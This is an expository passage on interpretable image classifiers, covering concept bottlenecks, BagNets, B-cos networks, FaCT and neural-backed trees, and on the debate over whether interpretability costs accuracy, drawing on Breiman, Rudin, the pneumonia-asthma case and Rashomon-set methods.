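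Zhang and colleagues' sketching system uses a concept bottleneck for facial expressions. The network is trained to keep its Grad-CAM map for each concept near the expected part of the face, so a map in the right place is partly a result of that training. It also doesn't rule out leakage in the concept's value.

Newer work measures leakage directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares how much information the predicted and true values of a concept carry about the label. If goldfinches and siskins are equally common in the example above, the true value of "yellow breast" carries no information about the species, but the predicted score carries one bit, which is enough to tell the two apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones,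 starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the classifier trained on the predicted concepts performs better, those predictions contain extra information about the label.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concept-to-label leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two later designs (CEM and ProbCBM), and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM scores this low only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts, though clean, don't explain the label. The comparison used one training run per design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

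Some designers deliberately let extra information through because a list of concepts is rarely complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes hybrid models that add unnamed units to the bottleneck, and notes that restricting such models to the bottleneck can substantially reduce their performance. The extra information can therefore improve accuracy, but it weakens the explanation. Koh and colleagues warn that a direct route from image to label prevents anyone from cleanly correcting a single concept, because that route may still carry the old value.

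### Adding up evidence from patches

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, score each small patch of an image for every class without using the rest of the image, then average the patch scores. A map of these scores therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the result, but not how the network arrived at the patch's score. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among the top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

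The restriction also makes a BagNet nearly insensitive to how parts are arranged. It can detect an ear and a paw, but averaging discards their positions, so a picture with the ear below the paw could get almost the same score as a picture of a normal dog.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) applies a similar idea to vision transformers. In an ordinary transformer, every patch vector takes in information from every other patch. In the paper's Hindered Transformer (HiT), only the class token collects information from the patches. Each patch vector passes through its own small network at every layer, which the class token skips. The final class token is therefore a sum of contributions from the patches, and a linear layer turns each contribution into an amount added to the class score.

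These amounts add up exactly to the score, but unlike in a BagNet, each patch's contribution depends on the other patches, because they affect its attention weight. Suppose two patches each have a value of 2 for "dog" and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They contribute 1.5 and 0.5, for a score of 2. If the model can no longer attend to the first patch, the second gets a weight of 1 and contributes 2, so the score doesn't change. The map correctly divides up the score for this image, but it doesn't show what the score would be without a given patch.

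The patches aren't perfectly separate either. Some layers average neighbouring patches in 2-by-2 blocks, and the map divides the credit equally among the four. Without this averaging, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.0% to 71.5%. In a smaller version, replacing the averaging with a convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolution mixed information between patches, which made the map less precise. This is the clearest evidence in the study that exact localization reduces accuracy, because the rest of the design stayed the same.

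Jeanneret and colleagues also checked post hoc methods against HiT's built-in map. On ImageNet, with insertion starting from a blurred image, HiT's map had an insertion score of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 0.45 for attention rollout on the same network. The built-in map scored better, but like any attribution map, it shows where the evidence is and not which features of a patch mattered.

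### One linear map for each image

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, do not divide the image into separate patches. They change the calculation in every layer so that the whole network reduces to one set of pixel weights for each image. A B-cos unit with input x and weights w of length 1 computes

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction, and B is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2. For the input (1, 0), the weighted sum and the cosine are both 0.6, so the output is 0.36. The unit has in effect multiplied the input by the weights (0.36, 0.48).

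Every layer has such effective weights, and multiplying them together gives a single weight for each pixel. Each pixel's contribution is its value times this weight, and the contributions add up to the class score. The same is true of a ReLU network without biases, which is why its gradient times input also adds up to the class score. The cosine encourages the weights to resemble the patterns they detect, because an input that points in another direction produces a weaker output. This tends to make the maps easier to read.

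The effective weights in a B-cos map are exact only for the image that produced them, so they can't be relied on to predict the model's output for another image. If the second value in the example changes from 0 to 1, the weights (0.36, 0.48) give an output of 0.84. The actual output is 1.39, because the new input is closer to the direction of w, which changes the effective weights.

### FaCT: adding concepts to an exact map

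A B-cos map shows which pixels contributed but not what the network recognised in them. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector inside the classifier as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The paper calls these entries concepts. The main models have dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and most use 16 or 32 at each position. The rest of the classifier receives only the rewritten vectors, so every score depends entirely on these concepts.

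Because all the other layers are B-cos layers, the class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. For one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score. FaCT mislabelled a basketball picture as "volleyball", and the breakdown showed that concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs had supported both labels. An ordinary attribution map would have marked the players without showing that the two labels shared these concepts.

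When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of their contribution, the score and the accuracy fell faster than with orderings from earlier importance measures. Part of this effect came from a few concepts that were active in every image, which the team suspects represent average features. Such concepts can hardly explain why one image got a particular label. The built-in ordering by contribution still did best when the team left these concepts in place.

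FaCT discovers its concepts without labels, so people don't have to list them in advance, but they do have to work out what each one means from the images that activate it most. In one study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than the individual channels of a B-cos network, though some concepts still got low ratings. Software can suggest names, but it named one concept that responds to limbs "flexible". FaCT calculates each concept's contribution exactly, but a wrong name can still make the explanation false.

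### Trees with neural networks inside

A tree can also make the final decision. The soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton proposed in 2017 replaces each yes-or-no condition with a weighted sum of all the pixels, which sets the probability of taking each branch. A person can display the weights at each node as a picture. On handwritten digits, the tree was about 94.5% accurate when trained on the labels alone and 96.8% when also trained to imitate a neural network that was 99.2% accurate. Because the tree works directly on pixels, it has no built-in way to recognize the same object in different parts of the image.

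Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2020, keep a full network and replace only its last layer. The method groups classes with similar final-layer weights, then combines the groups into a tree. At each node, the model compares the image's features with the average weights of the classes under each branch and turns the results into probabilities. If the root gives 0.9 to a branch of animals and the next node gives 0.8 to "dog", the probability of "dog" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Wan and colleagues reported that the trees matched or exceeded the accuracy of modern networks on standard photograph collections.

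The classifier actually follows this path, but the conditions along it have no built-in names. A person calls a branch "animal" because the classes below it are animals, though the network may be separating grass from roads. ProtoTree compares a patch of the image with a stored patch at each node, so a reader can see the condition but must still work out what the two patches have in common.

### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

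The table compares the designs with unrestricted networks by the percentage of test images each classifies correctly. ProtoPFormer, which Jeanneret and colleagues include in their comparison, adds prototypes to a vision transformer.

| Design | Dataset | Interpretable model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG-19 | CUB, cropped to the bird | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-152 | CUB, cropped to the bird | 78.0 | 81.5 |
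| ProtoPFormer, small | CUB | 84.9 | 83.0 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | CUB | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Concept bottleneck, independent | CUB | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| HiT, base | CUB | 79.0 | 84.9 |
| HiT, base | ImageNet | 75.0 | 83.6 |
| B-cos transformer, base | ImageNet | 74.4 | 81.1 |

Designs that don't restrict the main network lose little or no accuracy. ProtoPNet ranged from 2.9 points above its unrestricted counterpart to 3.5 below, and ProtoPFormer did slightly better than a transformer of the same size. HiT and the B-cos transformer restrict every layer and lose about 6 to 9 points. The independent concept bottleneck loses 6.5 points and scores 4.1 points below the joint version, whose concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

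Some of these comparisons are better matched than others. HiT's training closely followed that of its unrestricted counterpart, while the B-cos and ProtoPFormer rows combine results from different training procedures. FaCT is less accurate than the B-cos networks it builds on, by less than 3 points on ImageNet and less than 1 point on CUB. These losses add to any gap between B-cos networks and ordinary ones.

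Combining models can recover accuracy, but it lengthens the explanation. Chen and colleagues added the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images. Before any pruning, this gives each species 30 prototypes instead of 10, and a person has to check all of them to see the full reason for its score.

### How far each reason is the real computation

Of these classifiers, an independently trained concept bottleneck model with a linear label layer is the closest to a decision tree on tabular data. The label layer uses the same weights for every image, so a person can predict how correcting a concept value will change the output. However, the model doesn't explain how it derived the concept values from the image. If it mistakes a shadow for a black wing, a person can't tell why from the explanation. If the concept and label layers are trained jointly, the concept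 values may not even correspond to their names.

BagNets trace the score further back towards the pixels, because each patch's score depends on that patch alone. HiT and B-cos networks also account for the whole score, but the weights behind their maps change with the image, so each map explains a single result rather than the general rule. FaCT has the same limit, and it divides the score into concepts that people still have to interpret.

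ProtoPNet's similarities and a neural-backed tree's probabilities are equally real parts of the computation, but they come late, after an unrestricted network has determined which images are alike. The models' high accuracy therefore comes partly from that network, which they leave unexplained. The numbers behind "this head looks like that head" are correct, but "head" and "looks like" are interpretations that aren't guaranteed to match what the network computed.

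## The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

Some image classifiers designed to be interpretable are less accurate than unrestricted networks. Statisticians debated this trade-off long before these classifiers existed, mostly for tabular data with variables such as age and blood pressure. Interpretable models often lose almost no accuracy on such data, but the reasons for this don't carry over well to photographs.

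### Breiman's grades and DARPA's chart

Leo Breiman, one of the statisticians who created CART, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction in a 2001 paper. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. His answer was the random forest, which trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. A forest usually predicts better than a single CART tree, but nobody can follow all its trees at once. Rudin recalls in her 2025 essay on the paper that Breiman's friends in biostatistics told him doctors would choose interpretability over accuracy.

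The best-known chart of this claimed trade-off comes from DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, which included it when announcing a programme on explainable AI. The chart plots accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

According to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, Gary Marcus listed insufficient transparency among the faults of deep learning in *Deep Learning* (2018), along with its need for large amounts of data and its inability to tell causes from correlations. This claim is weaker than Breiman's, because a method can be both accurate and opaque even if a transparent method would have been just as accurate.

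In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) describe a continuing disagreement between those who expect accuracy to fall as models become easier to explain and those who consider such losses uncommon in practice.

### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Patients at high risk would be admitted to hospital, and those at low risk would take antibiotics at home. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, puts the death rate at about 10% and says one goal was to compare machine-learning methods, including logistic regression and rule learning.

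A neural network was the most accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The rule learner found that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively, often in intensive care, which saved lives. But a program that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk. The neural network had learned from the same records and probably contained the same pattern. Nobody could read the network to check for this pattern or find similar ones, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

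Two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem. They started from the usual view that accurate models such as neural networks and random forests are hard to understand, while logistic regression and single trees are often much less accurate. Their alternative was a generalized additive model (GAM), which computes a separate function of each input and adds the results:

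score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Each function can have any shape, and a person can inspect its graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line. The team's version can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can display as heatmaps.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the original study. It had also learned the asthma pattern, which was now visible as one term in the sum. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana writes that people could easily recognise and remove such patterns, which had kept complex models out of use.

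Suppose the asthma term subtracts 0.6 from the logarithm of the odds of dying, which multiplies the odds by about 0.55. A doctor can set this term to zero and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Deleting asthma from a neural network's training data would be less reliable, because other inputs, such as the patient's medication, might still indicate asthma.

The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 therefore came from using logistic regression, and a more flexible interpretable model later closed it. The case is better evidence that the size of the loss depends on which interpretable models people have tried, although it is often cited as evidence for the trade-off.

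### Rudin's objection

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She points out that DARPA's chart of this trade-off was not based on data and that its axes had no units. A fair chart would also have to compare methods from the same period, and she questions judging interpretable models by comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

In her 2025 essay, Rudin similarly argues that Breiman treated his B for CART as a grade for all decision trees, although CART can miss better trees of the same size. His other standard example of a simple model was linear regression, which is too rigid for many problems. In a linear model of rearrest, for instance, each extra year of age must change the risk score by the same amount, whereas an additive model can let the risk fall steeply in early adulthood and then level off.

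Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records included notes typed by dispatchers and accounts of electrical cables from the nineteenth century. She reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same version of the data. The larger gains came from showing interpretable models to the power company's engineers, whose comments helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions. The team's most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs.

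This example reverses the trade-off, because being able to read the model led to better predictions. DARPA's chart could not show this effect because it is based on fixed data. However, a team could also use a complex model to find errors in its data, so the project doesn't show how much of the gain required an interpretable model.

Credit scoring provides an example from outside Rudin's own work, which Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at the company Fair, Isaac, described in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models used 27 to 36 facts about each applicant, and all performed equally well on the test sample. Hoadley's scorecard, a kind of additive model, did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and cites later experiments on newer credit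 data with the same result.

The short rule list that matched COMPAS at predicting rearrest also fits Rudin's view. But she helped develop several of the interpretable methods in these examples, and people who report success with a simple model have usually chosen the problem themselves. COMPAS was not a strong baseline either, since nobody had trained it on those records. The examples refute the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate, but they don't show how often the loss of accuracy is negligible.

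### Why noise makes simple models competitive

Rudin also offers an explanation, based on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many different models can describe the same data about equally well. If C(T) is a tree's error plus a penalty for its leaves, T* is the tree with the lowest total, and ε is a chosen tolerance, the Rashomon set is

R = { T : C(T) ≤ (1 + ε) C(T*) }

where T ranges over all trees up to some maximum depth. Suppose the best tree has four leaves and an error of 17%, and each leaf costs 0.02. Its total is 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25. With ε = 0.03, the limit is 0.2575, so another four-leaf tree belongs to the set if its error is at most 17.75%. A five-leaf tree needs an error of at most 15.75%.

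Rudin calls a problem noisy if the input doesn't determine the label. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record can behave differently after release, so no model can predict both correctly from those facts. She argues that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which leads to worse results on new cases. The person training the model responds by choosing from a simpler class of models. Within this class, a larger share of the models perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simpler still.

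Noise also has a more direct effect, which a small calculation shows. Suppose a label is "yes" or "no" and chance flips it with probability ρ. A model that would be wrong on a share e of the unflipped labels is then wrong on a share

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

of the labels it actually meets. The table compares three models.

| Model | Error without noise | Error when 30% of labels flip |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0% | 30% |
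| Medium | 1% | 30.4% |
| Simple | 4% | 31.6% |

If a user accepts any model within two percentage points of the best, the simple model is acceptable only when the labels are noisy. Noise doesn't help it find the underlying pattern, but the complex model loses most of its advantage because no model can predict which labels were flipped.

The last step of Rudin's argument goes from many good models to a simple one. She imagines a ball containing every function close to a complicated curve. If the ball is large enough, it also contains smoother curves, and one of these may be simple enough to interpret. This works only if the simpler class of functions can approximate the complex one. A large Rashomon set can consist entirely of complicated models, so its size alone does not guarantee an interpretable member.

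In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) explains that a user can have both accuracy and interpretability if the set of accurate models overlaps with the set of interpretable ones. Otherwise, the user has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Whether the sets overlap depends on the problem, so we can't settle it in advance by assuming that Breiman's rule is true or false.

### Listing the good trees

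With decision trees, software can now search for the overlap directly by listing the trees in the Rashomon set, but the number of candidates makes this difficult. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4 with only 20 yes-or-no inputs. The good trees are usually a tiny fraction of the total.

SORTD, an algorithm from Arslan and colleagues that lists good trees in order, keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split and combines them as needed. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, where lower is better. The best combination totals 0.20. The next one must replace either the left subtree, for a total of 0.50, or the right one, for 0.42, so SORTD returns the 0.42 combination and saves the other for later. Arslan and colleagues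 report that SORTD is up to a hundred times as fast as the previous method.

PRAXIS, the algorithm that Heile and colleagues propose, gains more speed at the risk of missing some trees. For each possible split, it uses a fast method to build a reasonable subtree on each side, and it discards the split if the two subtrees' combined errors exceed a limit. Each leaf also counts as a fixed number of errors. Suppose the limit is 100 and the quick subtrees have 40 errors on the left and 50 on the right. The total is 90, so PRAXIS keeps the split and searches the left side for subtrees with up to 100 − 50 = 50 errors. If it finds one with 35, it can allow up to 65 on the right. PRAXIS misses a good tree only if the quick estimates are too high at some point in the search.

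On a dataset of 5,000 customers with 472 yes-or-no inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took more than 34 hours. On a physics dataset with 11 million cases, PRAXIS finished in about 40 minutes, while none of the three competing algorithms finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. On every dataset where an exact algorithm could produce the complete set of trees, PRAXIS found more than 98% of them on average. Nobody can check this share on the largest problems, because no complete set exists for them.

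These algorithms make it much easier to choose among good trees, but they don't test Breiman's claim, because they compare each tree only with the best tree of limited depth. A neural network might be far more accurate than any of these trees.

### Photographs as a non-noisy problem

Rudin limits her argument in a way that matters for image classifiers. She describes computer vision as non-noisy, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Complex neural networks dominate such problems, but she says that they have made no comparable difference on noisy ones. Judging from the table above, this may be because a simple model's four-point disadvantage appears in full when no part of the label is unpredictable.

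In her earlier paper, Rudin is more optimistic about images and writes that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The two positions are compatible if the interpretable part comes late in the computation, as it does in prototype networks.

Image networks also have a Rashomon effect. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually gives two sets of weights with similar accuracy. Having many accurate networks hasn't led to a readable tree over pixels, because small trees can't approximate what the networks compute. For images, the number of accurate models therefore matters less than Rudin's second condition, that simple models can stand in for complex ones.

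Some image tasks have noisy labels, however. A chest X-ray doesn't determine whether the patient will be alive in five years, and two radiologists may grade the same scan differently. A simple model could be competitive on such a task if its inputs were measurements, such as heart width, that a person or another program had taken from the scan, but noisy labels wouldn't make the raw pixels any easier for it to use.

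### Interpretability as a constraint

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain mathematically why both sides can point to real examples. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that someone has divided the available models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, and then they ask what happens if training may choose only from the interpretable set. A model's error on new cases has two parts:

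error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, so removing models from the set can never reduce it. The estimation error is the extra error that occurs because training uses a limited sample and may pick the wrong model. A smaller set often reduces the estimation error because it contains fewer models that fit the sample by chance.

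The numbers in the next table are invented, and the estimation error is assumed to be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training cases, as in the standard bound that Dziugaite and colleagues use.

| Training cases | Unrestricted set | Interpretable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% + 8% = 18% | 12% + 3% = 15% |
| 10,000 | 10% + 2.5% = 12.5% | 12% + 0.9% = 12.9% |
| 100,000 | 10% + 0.8% = 10.8% | 12% + 0.3% = 12.3% |

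The restriction improves accuracy by three points with 1,000 cases but lowers it by a point and a half with 100,000. Two researchers could study the same problem and reach opposite conclusions about the trade-off because one had more data.

Problems without noise can favour the unrestricted set even more. If its best model makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases, so ten times as much data cuts it to a tenth rather than about a third. An interpretable set whose best model still makes errors may not get this faster rate. This fits the success of neural networks on large photograph collections, but it doesn't prove that the faster rate is the cause.

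Requiring a model to be interpretable can also make it harder to train. Dziugaite and colleagues use a rule of the form "yes if A, B or C", where each of the three parts is a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is easy to read, but computer scientists have proved that no efficient algorithm can always learn one in this form, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. The same rule can also be written as a much longer list of three-condition groups, where at least one condition in every group must hold. An efficient algorithm can learn this longer version when some three-part rule fits the data perfectly. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the algorithm has 64,000 possible groups to consider, so the result may be too long for anyone to read.

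The analysis assumes that interpretability is a yes-or-no property settled before anyone looks at the training data, and that training finds the best model in the set. Neither is quite true in practice. The analysis also can't predict the outcome for a particular problem, because nobody knows in advance how large the two kinds of error will be. To find out how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model, someone has to train both kinds of model and compare them.

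### Measuring the price

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose reporting the cost as a curve. For each level of complexity, such as the number of splits in a tree, they look for the most accurate model that stays within it. One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on standardised scales:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

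Height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. These figures are enough to calculate the mean squared error of the best model of each size.

| Inputs used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.04 |
| Height | 0.42 |
| Height and weight | 0.25 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first input, and a user can decide whether the second is worth the extra complexity. The weight term is also hard to interpret. It is negative, even though heavier children tend to be older, because it corrects for height and weight rising together.

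Bertsimas and colleagues argue that size is an incomplete measure of interpretability for this reason. Someone who reads the formula from left to right first sees a rough but sensible prediction from height, with an error of 1.13, and then a correction that reduces the error to 0.25. Someone who starts with weight sees a prediction with an error of 4.74, which is worse than using no inputs at all. They therefore propose measures that also account for the model's accuracy at each step of the explanation.

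An average loss of accuracy can hide large differences between cases. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs a rule list with a complex model and lets the user choose between them for each prediction. One of its rule lists uses a survey about friends, family and exposure to violence to predict whether a child will commit an offence.

| Rule | Share of children covered | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the complex model |
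|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Over all the children covered, the rules are right about 88.3% of the time and the complex model about 89.4%. The readable rule is as accurate as the complex model for most children, but for the few who reach the fourth rule, it is 19 percentage points less accurate and barely better than a coin flip. Using the first rule and leaving the other cases to the complex model would keep its full accuracy and still explain more than four-fifths of the predictions.

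Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people how much accuracy they would give up for a rule they could read, and discarded ten responses that failed a check. About 80% accepted a relative loss of up to 4%, which would reduce an accuracy of 90% to 86.4%. At a loss of 5%, about another fifth switched to the complex model. At least 30% still preferred the rule when it was a quarter less accurate. Most participants were computer science or business students making hypothetical choices, so doctors and patients might answer differently.

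### The case for validation

Some writers on medicine doubt that patients should accept a less accurate system because it is easier to interpret. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy and reliability can matter more in medicine than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have harmed patients with treatments whose explanations seemed convincing. On this view, evidence that a system improves diagnosis is a better reason to use it than an account of how it reaches its answers.

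London's argument is strongest when no interpretable model can match the accuracy of an opaque one. If the two are equally accurate, the argument is no reason to prefer the opaque model. Fazelpour adds that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. A doctor who can see that a risk score ignores a patient's unusual symptom can take the symptom into account, so a slightly less accurate but interpretable model could still lead to better decisions.

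Ghassemi and colleagues made a related argument in 2021 against relying on post hoc explanations in health care. They argued that current methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and that developers should instead validate their systems thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals. Studies of attribution maps in health care largely support their criticism of these methods. Rudin shares that criticism but recommends replacing the opaque model instead of validating it.

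Testing on new data can reveal faults that an explanation would miss. A classifier that relies on one hospital's X-ray tag will probably do worse at a hospital that uses a different tag, and a test there would expose the problem even if no one had thought to look for tags. Testing the horse classifier on photographs from another source would probably have exposed its reliance on a watermark.

The asthma pattern is harder to catch this way. Other hospitals also gave patients with asthma more intensive care, so their records would have shown the same lower death rate, and the neural network's predictions would have looked correct. The harm would have begun only when doctors used the predictions to decide whom to send home. A carefully monitored trial could have detected it, but would have exposed patients to the risk. A doctor who read the rule could have objected to it before the trial began.
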